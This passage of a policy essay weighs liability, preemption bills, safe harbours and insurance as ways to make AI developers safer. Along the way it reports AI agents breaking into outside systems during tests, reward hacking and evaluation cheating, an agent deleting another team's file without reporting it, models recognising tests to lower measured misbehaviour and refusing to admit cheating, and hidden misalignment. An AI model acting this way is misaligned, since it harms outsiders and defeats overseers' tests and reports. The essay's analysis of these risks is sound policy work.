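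That happened with airbags in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where an injured driver argued that Honda should have fitted one. The federal car safety law provided that meeting a federal standard did not exempt a carmaker from liability at common law, the law that judges have developed case by case. The Supreme Court blocked the suit anyway. Regulators had deliberately required airbags in only some cars, and the Court held that suits over missing airbags were an obstacle to that policy, according to Kreindler's *The Future of Federal Preemption in Aviation*.

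Congress has been cautious about preempting state AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan later proposed narrower versions, first in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and the following month in the FRONTIER Act.

| | Great American AI Act (June 2026 draft) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) |
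|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | Laws that put new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports |
| Common-law claims | Expressly preserved | Not mentioned, but generally applicable laws survive |
| State laws protecting children | Uncertain if compliance requires changes to training | Expressly preserved |
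| How long preemption lasts | Three years | No end date |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists common-law remedies among the things the draft would leave unchanged. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) accordingly advises companies not to expect relief from product liability suits.

The FRONTIER Act lacks that explicit protection. Ordinary negligence and product liability suits should survive, because they rely on general rules that do not target AI developers. But the bill would displace any state "requirement" on the subjects it covers, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word "requirements" in a medical device statute included common-law duties. A developer might therefore argue that a jury could not hold it liable for failing to publish test results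 or hire an outside auditor. California's attorney general could face the same objection if he asked a judge to order OpenAI to do either.

A developer could also borrow the reasoning from *Geier* and argue that holding it liable would obstruct federal policy if a licensed verifier had accepted its precautions. That argument looks weak at present because the airbag rule in *Geier* deliberately gave carmakers a choice of safeguards, and the FRONTIER Act does not do the same for developers. In 2011 the Supreme Court let a suit over a missing shoulder belt go ahead because protecting the carmaker's choice had not been an important federal aim. The argument would be stronger if the Commerce Department wrote rules that deliberately left developers such a choice. To be sure of blocking it, Congress would have to rule out implied preemption as well as preserve common-law claims, because preserving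 them was not enough in *Geier*.

The June draft might displace a new state statute that made developers strictly liable for harm from training dangerous models, because courts could treat the statute as a regulation of development. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice rather than what it is called. The FRONTIER Act would probably allow such a statute, since strict liability is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting.

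The FRONTIER Act could also leave a gap in oversight. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that preemption would start immediately while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. Developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks, and they would not need a verifier's assessment until at least a year after the government had licensed a verifier able to take on the work. In the meantime, states might be unable to enforce their own rules, although a court could decide that a law already in force, such as SB 53, does not impose "new" obligations.

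The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. There is therefore not yet much of the patchwork of state rules that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says preemption would avoid. Bullock argues, more convincingly, that a federal law could let the Commerce Department write and update detailed rules that no state agency has the staff to manage. He still concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, mainly because it would block stronger laws that states might pass between 2027 and 2029.

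### Protecting auditors and developers

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The FRONTIER Act has one for licensed verifiers. If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious injury that resulted from its wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in ordinary civil suits, and they would lose if the verifier had followed the bill's rules. A bank that lost $5 billion could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied.

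Some protection is justified, because a firm that earned $10 million from an assessment could not survive a claim for $1 billion, and few firms would do the work without a limit. But Congress could instead cap a careless verifier's liability at several times its fee, so that the verifier would risk more than its licence but could still stay in business. The bill does not extend the immunity to developers, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

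Illinois considered a bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" from a frontier model if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, unless they had caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

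The bill would have removed liability where pressure from customers is weakest. A careless developer would still have paid for small accidents but could have owed nothing for a disaster. In the earlier example, a developer with $100 billion to lose spent $230 million on safety and left a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. With this protection, it would have no financial reason to spend more than it needed to write the documents and avoid a finding of recklessness. If it could do that without spending anything on safety, the chance of catastrophe would be 1%.

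Critics told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Illinois enacted its audit law, SB 315, that summer.

### Bills that would extend liability

Other legislators want to make lawsuits easier. The federal AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let victims sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would treat AI systems as products, settling a question that courts have faced in the chatbot cases. It would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability.

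The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would similarly make a company that uses someone else's AI system liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system, or if it deliberately misused the system and that misuse caused the harm. A company that only connected a model to its refund software would probably have done neither, so a victim would have more reason to pursue the company that trained the model.

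These bills deal with products, so they would do less about unreleased models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. To cover such a model, legislators would have to base liability on the danger of developing or testing it.

### Where developers stand

OpenAI's position on liability has changed quickly. In August 2025, it asked California's governor to let developers meet state requirements by following federal or international ones (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). Illinois's SB 3444 offered a similar choice and also protected developers from lawsuits, and OpenAI endorsed it in April 2026. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that by mid-May, after public criticism, the company had told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor".

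OpenAI still supported lighter state duties. It endorsed the approach that California, New York and Illinois share, calling it "reverse federalism" because the states would in effect create a national standard. In August, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it publicly backed SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe but could also gain from rules that hold back its competitors.

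Anthropic supported a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. When Amodei called for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. That accusation is harder to make when a developer supports liability rules that could cost it money in court, as Anthropic did with SB 3261. But support for a bill on harm to children is weaker evidence of whether the company would accept strict liability for an escaped model.

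### Exchanging liability for audited compliance

Some proposals would give developers protection from lawsuits if they meet a safety standard and let an outsider check their work. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that private organisations certify developers, who would then get some protection in injury suits.

The best argument for this bargain is that liability may achieve very little. Suppose the developer with $100 billion to lose expects the victims of a catastrophe to win only one time in ten. It then acts as if it had $10 billion to lose, and in the earlier example it spends nothing on safety. An audited standard that required $100 million of safety spending would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.37%. Protection from lawsuits might also make engineers more willing to write down problems and show them to auditors.

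Replacing liability with a standard looks much worse if victims are likely to win. The next table uses the same example but assumes that the developer is strictly liable and victims always win. It gives the expected harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe when a standard replaces liability, and when the developer must meet the standard but remains liable.

| Safety spending the standard requires | Standard replaces liability | Developer still liable, $100 billion to lose | Developer still liable, $500 billion to lose |
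|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $3.7 billion | $1 billion | $200 million |
| $300 million | $500 million | $500 million | $200 million |
| $460 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

Removing liability is harmless here only if the standard requires the developer to spend at least as much as it would have spent to avoid being sued. That amount is $230 million for a developer with $100 billion to lose and $391 million for one with $500 billion. So as the leading developers become richer, a standard has to be stricter to justify the same protection. The table leaves out litigation costs and the loss of useful products that developers might withhold for fear of being sued, so a standard that requires slightly less could still be worth accepting.

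Liability also gives a developer a reason to fix a danger that its auditor missed. If passing an audit brings complete immunity, the developer has a financial reason to keep quiet about the danger.

American medical device law offers a precedent for limiting liability in exchange for outside review. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court blocked the patient's main claims over the catheter, which the Food and Drug Administration had approved through its most demanding process, averaging 1,200 hours per device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a suit over a pacemaker go ahead. The pacemaker had gone through a shorter process, averaging 20 hours, which mainly checked whether it was equivalent to an existing product. SB 3444 would have given AI developers liability protection in exchange for publishing documents, with no government review of the model.

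A legislature could instead let a developer use a passed audit as evidence of reasonable care. A victim could rebut that evidence by showing that the developer had hidden a problem or ignored one the auditor missed. American courts already tend to treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care rather than as a complete defence. A careful developer would benefit somewhat from a strict audit, but would remain liable for failing to deal with dangers that only it knew about.

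## Which neglected safety problems these mechanisms can reach

Each of these mechanisms leads to a safer design only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to an AI system and charges a party that can pay. That party must also have foreseen the danger and known a fix. The table shows which of these conditions fails first for eleven problems, ordered roughly from easiest to reach to hardest. The last column matters because nobody can enforce a requirement without a way to check it.

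| Problem | First link that breaks | Most likely repair | Could an outsider check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that damage outsiders' systems | Tracing: the developer holds the logs | Statutory duties to monitor and report, then lawsuits | Yes, with simulations and log audits |
| Weak safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking | Tracing: victims may never learn that an attacker used AI | Statutory duties to test safeguards | Yes, by attacking the safeguards |
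| Poor security for model weights | Noticing: a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place | Statutory security duties and insurers' inspections | Mostly, as with other secure networks |
| Failures spread across many companies' agents | Tracing: no single system causes the loss | Statutory standards for a whole market | Partly |
| Risks from models used only inside the developer | Noticing: outsiders cannot see the models | Statutory reports and outside verifiers | Only with access to the developer |
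| Misalignment that tests do not reveal | Noticing: the model behaves well during tests | None yet; compulsory outside evaluation comes closest | No |
| Too little shared safety research | Charging: nobody owes damages for research it did not do | A mutual insurer or public money | Spending yes, usefulness rarely |
| Race dynamics | Charging: a developer does not pay for risks its rivals take to keep up | Rules or agreements that bind every leading developer | Partly |
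| Diffuse harm to elections or institutions | Tracing: no victim can tie a loss to one system | Election and media law | Rarely |
| Government use | Charging: governments are often immune | Limits that legislators place on agencies | Only if the government allows it |
| Freely released weights from a developer with no local assets | Charging: victims cannot collect | Liability for local companies that use the model | Yes, but the developer can ignore the result |

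### Agents, safeguards and stolen weights

Investigators can find, reproduce and count attacks by agents, but how many they find depends on how hard the developer looks. Anthropic's July search of its own tests found three break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January. The July search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Without the outside request for records, Anthropic might never have contacted the fourth victim.

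All four attacks happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests online. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress that it later walked back, blamed this error rather than misaligned goals in the models (goals that their developer did not intend). An insurer or regulator can address such configuration errors today by requiring proper isolation and sending someone to check it, but it has no comparable way to require good goals.

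It can, however, require a low rate of bad behaviour. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model hacking tests in which language models simulated all the surrounding computers, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra attacked targets outside the test's limits more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts, not what the filters would let through. A buyer or a regulator could still set a maximum rate for these attempts, and the higher rate in Astra suggests that customers had not been demanding one.

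Safeguards against misuse can also be measured. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security start-up Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons gets past a model's safeguards. That chance was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need 24 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once against OpenAI's model and 11 against Google's. Real attackers learn from their failures, but a developer can also suspend an account after the third suspicious request, so an insurer would want to test both how well the model blocks single requests and how the developer responds to repeated ones.

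Testing a safety filter once, at release, is not enough. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological misuse that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document. A paid outsider who regularly attacked the live product might have found the gap much sooner. A statute suits this problem better than a contract, because ordinary customers gain nothing from a biology filter and are inconvenienced whenever it blocks a harmless question. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei lists Anthropic's strict biological safeguards among its commercially costly decisions. A rule for every developer would remove the advantage of weaker safeguards.

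Developers already have a reason to protect their model weights, since a thief could sell or copy their most valuable asset, but they bear only part of the harm from a theft. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and cost outsiders $6 billion in crimes committed with the stolen model, the developer takes only a quarter of the harm into account. Security engineers know many of the precautions, and hired intruders can test them before a real theft occurs.

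### A cheating rate that an insurer could price

Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, also measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. That team had not asked the agent for anything, so the deletion is a small example of harm to an outsider.

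The rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table also shows what an insurer might charge the refund company from the earlier example if its agent ran on each model. These estimates assume that the agent has 1,000 chances a year to cheat, that one cheat in 50 leads to a claim, that a claim costs $20,000 on average, and that the insurer adds a 50% margin.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Illustrative yearly premium |
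|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $4,800 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $24,600 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $48,000 |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | $111,600 |
| SpaceX Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $305,400 |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $376,800 |

With differences this large, the refund company would have a strong reason to choose a safer model even if it cost more to run. This would put pressure on developers without a lawsuit. Buyers could apply the same pressure through contracts that require the supplier to use a model below a stated rate. However, the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a strict limit would leave buyers with little choice.

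The premiums are based on the assumption that an agent cheats as often at work as in the test. Gray Swan wrote scenarios in which cheating was possible, and nobody has yet published claims data that would show how well the scores predict losses. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point may also be due to chance. The gap between Google's models is too wide to be due to chance, which suggests that a developer has some control over how often its models cheat.

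Cawley (2026) reports the view that minor cheating is a warning of how a model may behave in more serious settings, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. There is some evidence for this view in an August finding by Anthropic researchers that models which had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in worse ways, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). An insurer might therefore use a model's cheating rate to learn something about dangers it cannot test directly. But this would work only as long as developers lowered the rate by making their models more honest.

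### Meeting the measure and missing the risk

Once money depends on a score, a developer can improve the score without improving the model. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of runs when it does not realise that it is in a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is

*(1 − 0.8) × 10% = 2%*

A developer that made its model more honest could reach the same 2%. The insurer would charge both developers' customers $12,000, even though average annual claims would be $8,000 for the honest model and $40,000 for the model that recognises tests.

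If losses were small and frequent, the insurer would soon notice that it was losing money on one of the models, and would raise the price or change the test. With catastrophic losses, it may have no claims to learn from until one bankrupts it. A bad test can therefore stay in use longest for the harms where society most needs a reliable one.

This can happen without the developer intending it. Training rewards whatever lowers the score, and a model may learn to recognize the test because that is easier than learning to be honest. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on various alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

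Models also cheat on evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, where it can make a model look more capable than it is. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. The American standards agency NIST warns that the problem may grow if more capable models get better at finding new ways to cheat. Evaluators therefore have to read what a model did as well as its score, which takes longer and costs more.

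Companies can game a requirement even when their models don't. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that insurers facing greater AI liability might demand "symbolic safeguards" that help in court but leave the system just as dangerous. For example, a company whose AI agent issues refunds could require an employee to approve every large one, and the employee could approve 400 an hour without reading them. The company would have a signed record of human oversight, but criminals could still use the agent to steal.

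Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they do not end up in training data. Evaluators can also replace their tests often, compare the results with logs of real use, and measure several kinds of behaviour at once. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra had become more likely to attack outsiders. Two months later, a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have fixed the problem between versions, or the two tests may measure different things, and an insurer that used only the cheating rate could not tell which.

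### When the evidence runs out

Insurers cannot yet price the risk that a model has dangerous goals that no test reveals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate this risk. The company argued that severe hidden misalignment across most situations was "very unlikely" in the models it had in July. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

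METR published its review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards or its success in training good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples the company left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

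The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A fuller investigation might have raised or lowered their confidence.

Several reassuring findings may share a weakness, which is one reason to doubt them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and that each of four checks would miss such a model half the time. If the checks fail independently, a model that passes all four has a 0.7% chance of being dangerous. If they all miss the same models because those models are good at hiding, the chance is still 5.3%, and the last three checks add nothing. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes.

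An underwriter who read METR's review could assign a low probability of catastrophe to the models of July 2026. But that estimate would depend on the models' limited capabilities, and the underwriter would have to replace it for each new model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June and could not find the upper limit of what it could do. Partly on the basis of information from Anthropic, METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. As models improve, insurers and regulators will no longer be able to rely on such limits and will have to rely on the evidence about goals and safeguards that METR found inadequate.

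Outside evaluation can still help, because a skilled outsider may find that a developer's case is weak even if nobody can say how large the risk is. A regulator could then reject the case, although it could not tell the developer what a strong one would contain.

### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026 Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. Buyers cannot test such a model, and victims do not know it exists. The model may write the code for the next model, run experiments and have access to the company's computers, so a flaw in it could spread to later systems.

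Developers have sometimes let outsiders examine how they use AI internally. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from agents working inside their companies, which METR reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In a deeper study of Anthropic that autumn, METR reviewed extensive private data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

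The public cannot check that judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers move faster. METR published its overall conclusions freely and described the kinds of evidence that were missing. An insurer could ask to see the removed evidence under a confidentiality agreement, and a government verifier could have a legal right to it. Both would need staff able to interpret it, and METR says much of it had several plausible readings.

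Statutory duties are the most likely fix, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it becomes inconvenient. But the duties have to be specific. According to Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that the company's new compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defends the company's changes to its frameworks as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 also lets a developer keep its promises about internal models vague.

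### Losses that no single agent causes

When many companies' agents interact, they can cause a loss that none of them would have caused alone. Suppose 200 retailers' purchasing agents all read the same false report of a shortage. Each agent triples its order, which would be sensible if the report were true. Prices jump, and small shops that use no AI lose $40 million. The average retailer's share of that loss is $200,000, but each retailer can argue that its own agent behaved reasonably and that the shops would have lost almost as much without its order. Even if a court rejected both arguments, a shop that lost $5,000 would not sue 200 companies.

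The agents may run on different models, so there may be no single developer to blame either. An insurer that covered most of the retailers could see the pattern in its claims, but only if the victims were able to make claims.

American stock exchanges partly addressed a similar problem after the crash of October 1987 by introducing automatic pauses that stop trading when prices fall too far in a day. An online marketplace could pause orders when hundreds of agents suddenly behave alike, and a regulator could require such pauses and test them in a simulation. This would work for harms that pass through one marketplace, but less well for harms from agents that deal with one another directly.

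### Beyond the reach of liability

Gabriel Weil, who would make liability the centre of AI regulation, has also written one of the clearest accounts of its gaps, *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024). It begins with safety research, which is a *public good*, meaning that one developer can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, and that it is hard to stop them from using it.

Suppose a new safety technique would cost $30 million to develop and would reduce expected harm by $10 million at each of five developers. It would prevent $50 million in expected harm overall, but no developer will fund the research on its own. Full liability does not change this, because a developer that pays for all the harm it causes still saves only $10 million. Weil suggests funding such research through prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy.

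The industry-owned mutual that Trout proposes would save the whole $50 million and could afford the research, but only if liability were strong. If developers expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, the mutual would save $10 million and would also refuse to fund the research. Liability can also help after a technique is published, because a victim can cite it as a precaution that a careless developer failed to take.

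Race dynamics are harder to reach. A developer that releases a model early may lead its rivals to cut their testing, which might add $200 million to the expected harm from their models. No court will make the first developer pay for that added harm. In a related case that Weil describes, a leading developer publishes details of its model and training data, slower rivals catch up, the leaders feel pressed to move faster, and everyone becomes less careful. He thinks holding the developer that published the details liable would be neither feasible nor appropriate.

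Industry-wide rules can do more. If a statute delays every new model by a month for testing, no developer falls behind by complying, unless a foreign competitor is exempt. Developers can also slow down voluntarily. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety. Outside groups that could verify promises to slow down are now much discussed. An outsider could probably measure how much computing power a developer uses, but it would be harder to confirm that the developer had spent the extra time making its models safer.

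Weil gives misinformation and election interference as examples of harm whose chain of causes is too long for liability to reach. If a campaign of AI-written falsehoods changes one vote in 200, it could decide a close election, but no voter could prove a personal loss that a court would compensate. Some of the people behind such a campaign may already be breaking election law. Under the EU's code of practice, developers are meant to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which may lead to better safeguards against using a particular model to run a campaign. But the code cannot protect trust in institutions from millions of separate, lawful uses.

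Lawsuits also do little to restrain governments. The US government accepts liability for some of its employees' negligence, but not for discretionary policy decisions or combat. Its suppliers may also be protected. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape a design-defect claim if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers it knew about. Even where victims can sue, taxpayers bear the cost, and Weil points out that officials respond more to political than economic incentives. He suggests building AI systems that refuse to break the law on an official's behalf. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows why a vendor might struggle to sell such systems, although a legislature could require agencies to buy them.

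### Models from abroad

A foreign developer is liable if its model hurts someone in a country with strict rules, but the victim may be unable to collect if the developer owns nothing there. Weil adds that strict rules could drive AI development to more lenient countries. He proposes treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient can probably sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Tran looks to international arrangements for nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, which can pay victims from a common fund without settling who was at fault. Such a fund would encourage safety only if careless developers paid more into it.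 Tran also doubts that countries competing over AI would agree to one soon.

Freely released weights make the problem worse because a developer cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can remove their safeguards. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests, though two closed models cheated more. Nvidia has ample assets in the United States, but an American victim might find it much harder to collect damages from Z.ai or Moonshot.

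Local companies that use such models are easier to reach. If they are liable for what their agents do, they have a reason to test a free model before using it, add their own safeguards or pay for a safer one. The Gray Swan scores would help them choose. None of this deters a criminal who downloads the model to attack a bank, so the bank has to rely on its own defences.

### What this means for safety research

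These mechanisms can give developers a reason to adopt a safety fix, but someone still has to invent it. Suppose researchers discover a change that would prevent $100 million of expected harm to outsiders and cost $10 million to install. A developer that expects to pay for 5% of the harm would avoid only $5 million in liability by installing the change, so it doesn't. If it expected to pay for 20%, it would avoid $20 million and install the change, leaving society $90 million better off. Stronger liability therefore makes research into such fixes more valuable.

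Developers who face the full cost of their accidents are also more willing to pay for safety research themselves. A foundation or government can therefore add more by funding work that these developers would still neglect. Tests and standards are good candidates. A new test benefits every insurer, buyer and regulator that uses it, so each would rather someone else paid for it. Developers know the most about where their models fail, but a developer with a poor model gains nothing from a test that reveals its failures.

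Better tests also strengthen the mechanisms, because an underwriter needs a test to offer a discount and a regulator needs one to enforce a limit. This argument applies most to harms like attacks by agents, where someone is ready to use the results. For race dynamics or government use, a precise measurement would change little unless someone also gained the power to act on it. Research on agreements between developers, or on limits for public agencies, might do more good for these problems.

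The priority for hidden misalignment is to learn what would count as evidence of it. Cotra worries that the enthusiasm for auditing and verification is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A standard written too early could direct money to the wrong tests for years. She argues that developing a good standard requires open evidence that other researchers can examine and dispute. Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence from METR's report was that it could speed up competitors, which is also a safety argument. A licensed verifier could study such evidence in confidence, but researchers elsewhere could not use it to build a better test.
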